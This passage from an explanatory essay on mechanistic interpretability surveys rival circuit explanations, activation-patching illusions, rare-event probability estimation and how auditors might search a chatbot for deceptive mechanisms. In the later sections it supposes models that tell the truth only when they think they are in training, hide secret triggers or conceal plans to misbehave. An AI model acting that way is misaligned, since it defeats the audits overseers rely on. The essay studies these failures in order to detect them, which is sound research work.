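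Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims again under a fixed procedure. The overclaim rate ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% with Mistral Large, and was 41.9% with Opus 4.5 this time. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They had set a target of 0.6 in advance, which the method ratings met at 0.66 and the wording ratings missed at 0.56. All seven models agreed on the wording of only about a third of the claims.

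The rate depends heavily on how a rater treats a few common words. The instructions put "encodes" and "the circuit" on the third rung, even when hedged, as in "may encode". But the checklist at the end of the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as an association claim. Reclassifying 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases lowers the original rate from 53.5% to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader could interpret the language, and that a gap doesn't make a finding wrong. The audit is good evidence that such wording is common, but it doesn't establish whether the share is nearer one third or two thirds.

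### Counting the rivals

Swapping activations left only one interpretation of the XOR network above. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is usually the case, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. They trained the networks to compute XOR and other logic gates, then searched for explanations in two ways.

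The first search started with circuits. It removed parts of a network in every possible combination, kept each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly on its own, and listed all the ways to interpret that circuit's neurons as logic gates. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

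The other search started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out its steps. A group counted only if it passed the swap test perfectly. The search tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 placements that passed, with at least one for each algorithm. Even perfect intervention results therefore didn't determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was carried out.

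The number of competing circuit interpretations grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, though the decline stopped being significant beyond four gates. This fits the idea that spare capacity creates alternative interpretations.

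These totals overstate the variety, since two circuits that differ in a single connection count as different. XOR also has only four input combinations, which provide very little evidence for ruling out explanations. But choosing the simplest explanation never narrowed the candidates to one in these experiments. The problem also arose beyond logic gates, in a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

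Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers have since found alternative circuits there too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. That study also compared two standard ways of disabling a neuron, setting it to zero and giving it a value from another input. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

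Whether a circuit appears specific to a task also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and blocks of neurons, with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were similar across examples of the same task, but they weren't specific to it, because they consisted largely of the same blocks for every task. The neuron circuits were specific to the task but changed from example to example. A circuit that recurs across examples may therefore just be a part of the model that is heavily used in many tasks.

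Small changes in the prompts can also change which circuit a method finds. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation. When they paraphrased the prompts that defined a behavior, a widely used method returned markedly different circuits. A researcher who reports one circuit from one set of prompts therefore doesn't show how much the circuit would vary with other prompts.

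Such differences can mislead a field for a while. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that their methods differed too much for the results to be comparable.

### When the overlap comes from a tie-break

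Finding the same circuit in two networks is some evidence that the circuit is more than an accident of one analysis. However, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows that the comparison itself can easily make two networks appear to share a circuit.

The transformers in this study were trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each task gave the model a few known facts and a goal, and the model had to name the next command. Four tasks involved a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. Five involved multiple rules. For example, to prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, the model had to choose the left side and then combine p with q. The names and the irrelevant facts were random, but the rules never changed, so differences between circuits couldn't come from a change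 in the task.

The main comparison was between an ordinary model and one in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. Both had eight layers of 128 attention heads and had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit:

- The core circuit is a compact set of attention outputs and neurons that preserves the right answer when everything else is disabled.
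- The extended support graph adds the components that read, route and write information around such a core.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph is the smallest tested set, taken from a learned ranking, that keeps the loss within a chosen budget.

To compare the two models' attention heads, they picked the ten heads with the most connections in each circuit and divided the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads in the two lists. The average was 0.666 on successful proofs, or about eight shared heads out of ten, and 0.554 on near misses. The overlap on successful proofs looks like strong evidence of a common circuit.

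Many of the heads were tied, however, and the software broke ties by head number. Both models number their heads the same way, so this rule tends to put the same heads on both lists. If all 1,024 heads tied, it would choose the first ten in each model, and the overlap would be perfect. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, leaving the models, circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028 and 0.027, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons.

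Groups of connections also overlapped little, at 0.163 and 0.142, compared with 0.155 and 0.137 for a random baseline that took the scores into account. Another scoring method, which produced no ties at the cutoff, gave a head overlap of 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 expected by chance. High overlaps could also be close to a random baseline. When Sheng and Fu repeated an extraction on the same model, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but at 75% sparsity random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

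The evidence doesn't support the claim that the two models share particular heads, but it doesn't show that they work differently either. In one multi-rule example, information followed the same general route in both models, through different components.

Some results did hold when the analysis changed. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from three kinds of earlier training. When they repeated the core extraction, the models ranked in the same order by circuit size. The order also stayed the same in the other two circuits, whether they treated an attention head's query and key as one component or two. The circuit sizes differed by at most 2.4% of the available components. Circuits of the same size can contain different components, so these results support a claim only about size.

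Some "bridge" components appear in the circuit for a multi-rule task but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Disabling all of them in the sparse model reduced accuracy on multi-rule tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the matching single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is good evidence that the bridge components help combine rules in that model, whether or not the circuit is unique.

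The two groups of models that gained most from reinforcement learning on multi-rule tasks also had the largest shares of bridge components. This is weaker evidence, because the pattern rests on those two groups and the one that gained more had the smaller share. It gained 31 percentage points with a 16% share, while the other gained 25 points with a 34% share.

### Patching that opens a new path

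An intervention can also change a behavior by a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) is the classic demonstration. It examines activation patching, another name for the interchange interventions that Barez and colleagues suggest for testing proxies. Subspace patching copies only the part of one run's activations that lies along a chosen direction.

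In a toy network, an input x produces three activations, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The third activation carries x to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

We now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that points equally toward the first and second activations. The activations in the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and the patch changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied the third activation. The patch was nonzero because the first activation differed between the runs, but it changed the output only through the second. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries x.

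Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small when it completed the sentence about John and Mary. They searched one layer's neurons for a direction that records which name came first. Patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. But copying all of the layer's activations, which should have included that information, slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

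They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, that passed these checks. Patching along it reversed the model's preference, even after the same removal.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objected to calling the effect an illusion and showed that the removal test can reject a good direction. In the toy network, patching the third activation from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5. If we first remove the part of that direction that can't affect the output, the patch gives only 1.8, so the third activation fails the test even though it really carries x. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the suspicious patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would call a failure to find anything.

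Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated this second point. Several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter a lot even if changing it alone doesn't change the answer. They had also conceded that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating its activations swaps the good direction and the bad one.

The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, got nearly the same figures, and concluded that the layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. A successful patch therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it. Patching the whole layer is a useful additional check because it copies a complete set of activations that the layer produced on another input.

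### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can also produce rival descriptions, as in the example of the time of day on a circle. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in a dictionary half as large, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched entries to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so the entries contained information it had missed.

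A bigger dictionary may replace a smaller one's entries rather than add to them. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". One with nine entries can give each combination its own entry, so it needs only one to describe the blue square. Training the dictionary rewards sparsity, so it favors the nine combinations even if the network stores color and shape separately.

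To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a dictionary. It split an "Einstein" entry into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E, among others. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the correct entry out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the entries, so the breakdown is incomplete.

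"The network has an Einstein feature" is therefore a claim about a network and a dictionary of a particular size. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that works best for the task, and they aren't sure a correct set of features exists.

Joshi and colleagues are more optimistic that extra assumptions can narrow the choice. Their autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If the concepts vary enough across the pairs, a theorem guarantees that the method recovers them, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, the method can't separate them. Researchers can therefore check the assumption that the concepts vary enough, but they still need an intervention to show that the network uses the recovered concepts.

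### When several explanations do no harm

Méloux and colleagues consider the objection to their own results that uniqueness may not matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but give the same predictions, so engineers can launch a satellite without deciding which one is true. In the same way, someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works.

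The reply holds if every explanation in the equivalence class gives the same value for the observable, on every input and under every intervention that the claim covers. The two formulations of mechanics meet this condition because physicists can derive each from the other, but rival circuits have usually agreed only on the inputs tested.

In the XOR network, both interpretations give the right output for all four inputs, so either can be used to predict its outputs. But suppose an engineer wants to disable AND, which should leave a network that computes OR. An engineer using the correct interpretation would set h₂ to zero and get OR, while one using the other would set h₁ to zero and get a network that outputs 0 for every input.

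The same thing could go wrong in a real case if a developer tried to remove a dangerous ability by disabling a circuit for it. If a separate circuit is also sufficient, the ability survives, like the loan approval for the applicant with both a high income and large savings. The reply also failed an experimental test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

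Joshi and colleagues make the related point that success on practical test tasks supports a wider claim about interpretability only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They also accept that some tasks don't need a unique answer. To classify inputs, a researcher can use any representation that keeps the classes separable by a straight boundary, so mixing its features does no harm. To steer a model toward a concept, the researcher needs the right group of directions but may not need to tell them apart. Editing a single piece of knowledge, however, requires the individual direction.

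To test whether the differences between rival explanations matter, a researcher can repeat the analysis with paraphrased prompts, another way of disabling components, random tie-breaking or a different dictionary size, and then compare what the resulting explanations predict for the chosen observable. If the predictions disagree, the researcher can claim only what they have in common. Agreement strengthens the claim, but only against the rivals the researcher found.

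## Moving from average accuracy to claims about rare behavior

Rival explanations that agree on every test so far may still disagree about a behavior no test has triggered. Suppose a chatbot reveals someone's password on one input in a million, and a proxy agrees with it on 99.9% of inputs. They disagree on about 1,000 inputs in every million, and the leak can easily be among them. A proxy that never leaks anything could agree with the chatbot on 99.9999% of inputs, and an auditor who examined only the proxy would miss the leak.

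Training can fail to remove the leak for a similar reason. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that minimizing the average loss can leave a model with very bad outputs on a few rare inputs. If the leak adds 10 to the loss on one input in a million, the average rises by only 0.00001. But at that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would leak about 100 passwords a day.

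### How many clean tests a bound needs

A developer could simply test the chatbot many times. If the leak has probability p on each independently chosen input, the chance that N tests all come out clean is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

To rule out a leak rate of p with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough tests that, if the rate were p, the chance of all N being clean would be at most 5%. This requires N to be at least about ln(20)/p, or roughly 3/p. For a rate of one in a million, that is 2,995,731 clean tests. If one test finds a leak, the same confidence requires about 4.7 million tests. A thousand clean tests rule out only rates above about 0.3%. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the true probability is far below 1/N, the tests nearly always find nothing, so they can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

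The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader detects every leak. Three million tests made by paraphrasing 3,000 prompts may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent tests. If the grader misses half of the leaks, the number of tests needed doubles to six million.

The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs that the developer tested. Suppose the chatbot leaks whenever a message contains a certain string of symbols, which appears in one in ten million test inputs. Three million tests then have a 74% chance of finding no leak. If the string later spreads online and appears in one in 1,000 messages, the leak becomes 10,000 times as common, even though the developer tested correctly.

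The developer could still bound the rate of leaks if there were a limit on how much the inputs could change. If no input becomes more than r times as common as it was in the tests, the rate of leaks can't rise more than r-fold. With r = 10, the developer could still rule out a rate of one in a million with 30 million tests without a leak. But nobody can set such a limit for an attacker who searches for the string, or for inputs that the tests never contain. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. If every test looks like training to the model, r is infinite and no number of tests is enough.

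### Proving a bound from the weights

A claim about how a network behaves on untested inputs needs an argument from the network's weights. The strongest such argument is a mathematical proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of a network's mechanism to shorten such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

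There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by running the model on all of them. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list multiplies the number of lists by 64. A shorter proof uses a program that calculates a bound on accuracy directly from the weights, and an argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by how many operations the program needs.

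The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so if the largest number is 50 and the other three are all 45, the 50 gets about 99.4% of the attention.

Because the head averages what it copies, a model that answers correctly on certain simpler lists must also answer correctly on mixtures of them. To certify the list 12, 50, 31, 7, a program can check lists such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7, which contain the maximum, the last number and only one other. The number of cases is then on the order of 64 cubed instead of 64 to the fourth power. An even shorter proof is possible because attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. The program can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case and assume the worst case for them.

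| What the program checks | Operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give looser bounds because they make pessimistic assumptions about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It gives the unexplained parts the values that hurt accuracy most, whereas an ordinary ablation removes them or gives them typical values. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove parts of a language model. Unlike a proof, which must account for every possible way, a search can miss a worse one.

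Taking the worst case of each term separately can make a bound much too pessimistic. Suppose a model's margin of safety is the sum of y and z − y, where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The sum is just z, so it is never below 0. A program that minimizes each term separately gets 0 and −10, for a bound of −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first term and y = 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoid this by first averaging the second term over z, which gives ½ − y, and moving that average into the first term. The first term is then y + (½ − y), which is always ½, and the second is z − ½, which is at least −½, so the bound is 0. Without this trick, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

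How tight a bound is also depends on how faithful the explanation is. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on a number's size, and their bounds tended to be tighter for models that fit this description more closely. A researcher can therefore use the bound to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

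Even the 95.3% bound is far too weak for rare behavior. It leaves about 790,000 lists uncertified, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. But unlike three million clean tests, the proof certifies lists individually. If some lists become more common, the certified lists remain certified, and a researcher can recalculate the bound without new tests.

The main obstacle to extending the proof to longer lists and larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Each matrix in the attention calculation is a very simple matrix plus a small remainder that nobody can explain. When the researchers simplified the matrices separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful. Like the small signals discarded in the earlier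 chatbot example, the remainders add up to much more if they all act in the same direction, and a proof has to allow for that unless someone can show that it doesn't happen.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds on the noise with estimates of its typical effect, an approach that ARC, one of the project's funders, has been working on.

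### Estimating without a proof

A heuristic argument is a calculation that fills gaps with plausible assumptions, most often that two things are independent unless someone has found a connection between them. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the benefit with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the probability of the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

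This shortcut assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore wants its estimators to use an explanation of the network's structure that includes such connections. The explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, so an auditor could have a justified estimate without understanding the network in Lillicrap and Kording's sense.

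ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, though the term has no formal definition. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a simple calculation predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would give 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs and leaves the prediction for the rest unchanged. If the network always outputs 1, that estimate is far too low. ARC believes that in such a case a short explanation of the network's behavior exists, and that an estimator given this explanation would produce the right estimate.

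ARC conjectures that for any type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation, does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to use.

Wu and Hilton estimated how often a small transformer would rank a particular token first. One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Another records activations on ordinary inputs, splits each activation into a part that favors the token and a remainder, and recombines the parts. This turns 1,000 activations into a million combinations, so the token can rank first in some of them even if it did so on none of the original inputs. According to an account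 of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, methods that use the model's internals outperform naive sampling.

Parulekar and Liu found weaknesses in both groups of methods when estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The input searches often find no examples and return an estimate of zero. The recombination method wrongly treats the two parts of an activation as independent and tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

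Their alternative approaches the event in stages. It might start with 1,000 activations, keep the 10% that come closest to producing the token, make varied copies of them, and repeat. Nine stages reach a one-in-a-billion event, because (1/10)⁹ = 10⁻⁹. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method was more accurate than recombination in one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, recombination could do better because it usually erred by overestimating.

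The staged method draws its varied copies from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. If a secret trigger moves the activations into a region where this distribution puts almost no probability, the method may miss it. Parulekar and Liu could score their estimates because they knew the true probabilities for these small models, but a developer auditing a large model would have nothing to compare an estimate with.

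ARC's clearest result so far is for wide MLPs (networks of ordinary neurons, without attention heads) whose weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs.

For example, if a single neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus alone gives its average output after ReLU as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. For a whole network, the algorithm passes the means, variances and correlations of the activations from layer to layer. For more accuracy, it can also pass higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. With cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks like 1/n^K as the width n grows, so when K = 3, doubling the width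 reduces the squared error about eightfold.

In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was greater for rare events, which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues created by making the final step test whether a value exceeded 3. With N samples, the relative error of sampling is about 1/√(Np), where p is the event's probability. The error reaches 100% when p falls to 1/N, and below that a guess of zero is more accurate. When p is 100 times lower than 1/N, sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%. The algorithm's error at that probability was under 30%, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need.

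The most detailed version of the estimator did worse than sampling in networks with eight hidden layers. The main theorem is also limited, because it bounds the error averaged over random choices of the weights. A particular network can be an exception, and training selects exceptional weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) therefore compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The much harder inductive step would be to update the estimator after each step of training, as particular high-order quantities become important.

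Finding a hidden behavior may require following training as well as examining the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account of the agenda, explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no analysis of them could find a hidden behavior. ARC hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it, but according to the account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial example.

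ARC has publicized criticism of its plan. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, directed readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation built to account for good performance in training can omit a model's plan to misbehave later, since that plan contributes nothing to the performance, and that explaining every irrelevant detail as well would take too much space. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that the center now has much clearer answers to most such questions, but that they may not be more comforting.

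Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Christiano thinks explanations very likely exist for everything a network does, but puts the chance that finding them is about as easy as training the network below one half. That seems fair given the evidence, since the random-network result shows that reading weights can beat sampling at estimating the probability of rare events, but nobody has yet shown this for a network that learned something complicated.

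### When a search finds no deceptive mechanism

An auditor who can't get a proof or a reliable estimate may look for the dangerous mechanism directly. Suppose a team builds a proxy for a chatbot, examines its features and circuits, and finds nothing that looks like deception. To conclude that the chatbot has no deceptive mechanism, the team needs all of these premises:

1. Wherever deception would occur, the proxy works in the same way as the chatbot.
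2. The parts of the chatbot that the proxy omits can't produce deception, either alone or together with the parts it includes.
3. The team examined the proxy on inputs that would activate the mechanism, or used a method that doesn't depend on the inputs.
4. The team would recognize the mechanism if it saw it.
5. Training hasn't disguised the mechanism from this kind of search.

High agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't establish claims about rare behavior. It is hard to confirm that a proxy is faithful even for harmless behavior, and its fidelity is likely to be worst on strange inputs, like the scrambled request that Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace. The omitted parts can also be large, as with the uninterpreted corrections in transcoder proxies. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

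Two leading interpretability teams have also moved away from seeking complete accounts of models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from fully decomposing models toward work likely to help with safety within 18 months. These choices may be sensible, since auditors can catch a good deal of misbehavior with partial knowledge. But they make it less likely that auditors will soon be able to assume that nothing important is missing.

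The mechanism may be hard to recognize even in a perfect proxy. No single neuron can be deceptive, and a team could inspect every component, find each one harmless, and miss what they do together. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore argues for breaking a network into pieces that are simple and also unable to coordinate. Listing the entries in a dictionary does not show that they are unable to coordinate.

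Finding nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often the search would find a mechanism if one existed. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the chatbot contains a deceptive mechanism, and that the search never raises false alarms. If the search finds real mechanisms 60% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 4%. With a detection rate of 99%, the suspicion falls to about 0.1%. If the search can't detect this kind of mechanism at all, the suspicion stays at 10%.

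Auditors can estimate the success rate by having someone else plant deceptive mechanisms in test networks. If they find all 20 planted mechanisms, the same sampling calculation rules out success rates below about 86% with 95% confidence. At an 86% success rate, a clean result reduces the 10% suspicion to about 1.5%. However, planted mechanisms may be easier to find than ones that arise in training, so the success rate for the latter could be much lower.

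### Choosing between an average and a guarantee

Simon and colleagues have good reasons to prefer accurate average-case predictions for learning mechanics. Classical learning theory gave rigorous guarantees for simple models, but deep networks train and generalize better than those guarantees can explain. An engineer choosing a learning rate wants to know what will probably happen, and a bound that allows for every conceivable dataset would help little. If the prediction is wrong on one training run in 50, the engineer can repeat that run.

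Greenspan and colleagues want worst-case bounds because some failures can't be repeated and corrected. They say their framework should at least provide diagnostics if it can't provide guarantees, and a diagnostic that warns an auditor when a description is about to fail would already be useful.

How much an average reveals about rare behavior depends on the quantity being averaged. Suppose a chatbot makes ordinary mistakes on 1% of inputs, costing $1 each, and leaks passwords on one input in a million, costing $1 million each. The average cost per input is one cent for mistakes and one dollar for leaks, so a theory that perfectly predicted only the rate of ordinary mistakes would miss 99% of the cost. ARC's estimates are also averages, but they average whether a catastrophe occurs. If these estimates became reliable for trained networks, developers could train networks to lower them and so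 reduce a danger that had never appeared in the training data.

For ordinary use, a developer may not need a guarantee that covers every input. If a leak cost $1 million and occurred on one input in a trillion, leaks would cost a ten-thousandth of a cent per input on average. The chatbot might also leak on some inputs, which would make it impossible to prove that it never leaks, but leaks could still be extremely rare. That rarity doesn't protect against an attacker who can try inputs until one works. To stop attackers, the developer needs a bound that covers every input they could send, or a safeguard outside the network, such as not giving the chatbot access to passwords.

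## Writing down where a description stops being valid

An estimate of how often a chatbot leaks passwords in ordinary use doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so researchers need to state that limit beside the estimate. A validity statement records the claim in a simplified description, the conditions under which researchers checked it, its error under those conditions and its known failures. Researchers usually know most of this when they finish an experiment, but they spread it over a methods section, captions and an appendix, so people who cite the work can easily repeat the main result without the rest.

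### What a validity statement contains

The statement starts with the claim and its type. "The output hardly changes when we keep only four directions" and "the network computes depth with these four directions" are on different rungs of Pearl's causal ladder and need different evidence. Joshi and colleagues single out two papers whose wording suits their evidence. In one, sparse autoencoders "struggle to reach baseline", and in the other, probes "fail to generalise". These verbs describe how a tool performed without implying anything about what a network represents.

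The next things to record are the network and the checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Trott identifies a network by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, but the point in training matters too. For example, a Pythia model can have a strong previous-token head at the end of training but not at step 256.

The statement should list the inputs used to build the description separately from those used to test it. It should name the observable, the measure of error and, if the researcher has a use in mind, the error budget. It should also record what the researcher discarded, at what cutoff, and what replaced it. These details are easy to leave out. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, part of an online framework for evaluating claims about circuits, gives an example from GPT-2 Small's circuit for the sentence about John and Mary. The circuit's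 faithfulness is 87% when researchers replace the activations outside it with their averages, but under 50% with other removal methods, so the 87% means little unless the statement also gives the method.

The remaining entries cover what could be wrong, including rival explanations and assumptions, which are conditions that the claim needs but the researcher hasn't established. Failed tests and untested conditions need separate entries because a user should avoid the conditions where the description failed but can investigate the untested ones. The *Case Studies* separate them by grading evidence "Weak" when it is inadequate or contradicted, and "Not tested" when there is none. To find untested conditions worth listing, a researcher could start with the variations that Barez and colleagues want a finding to hold under, which include new random seeds, other settings of the method and paraphrased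 inputs.

### What papers disclose now

In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of how interpretability papers handle their assumptions. They chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and causal abstraction, a method for matching a network's activations to the variables of a simpler causal model. One person coded all ten. None of the papers had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Three included sensitivity analyses, but none included a test that could have refuted an assumption.

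Five of the ten papers used a measure of success, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without explaining how the measure could support it. Three more did so with caveats. The other two, including the paper on subspace patching by Makelov and colleagues, distinguished success from causation, and both were mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

Two people then coded a further 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they worked only from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers had one. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode the full texts, and they defend the choice on the grounds that readers see abstracts first. In their summary, they nevertheless claim more than the coders could have known, writing that "0/30 papers contain a dedicated identification-assumptions section".

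The other counts are even less certain. The coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substitute a measure of success for a causal argument, depending on how disagreements are settled. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement supports their case, since clear statements of assumptions would be easy to recognize. Unclear statements may be part of the reason, but a vague coding rule or an uninformative abstract would also make coders disagree.

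None of the first ten papers had such a section. Even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of all papers having one. They weren't a random sample, and Lin and Liu say they don't estimate how common the problem is. The audit does show that prominent papers from several branches of the field have been published without such a section, so the section can't be a firm requirement.

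Lin and Liu propose a rule with five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it.
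5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

The idea comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused an outcome normally state what must be true for their data to show it. For the GPT-2 circuit that chooses between John and Mary, this would mean stating three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route by which the network picks the name, that patching doesn't open a route that is normally unused, and that the gap between the two names' scores captures the behavior. Makelov and colleagues later showed how the second kind of assumption can fail. If the assumption had been stated, readers would have known to look for that failure.

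The rule applies only to causal claims. It does not require disclosure from someone who reports only that a proxy agrees with a network on 99% of inputs, although that figure can mislead a user just as badly.

### How the proposals compare

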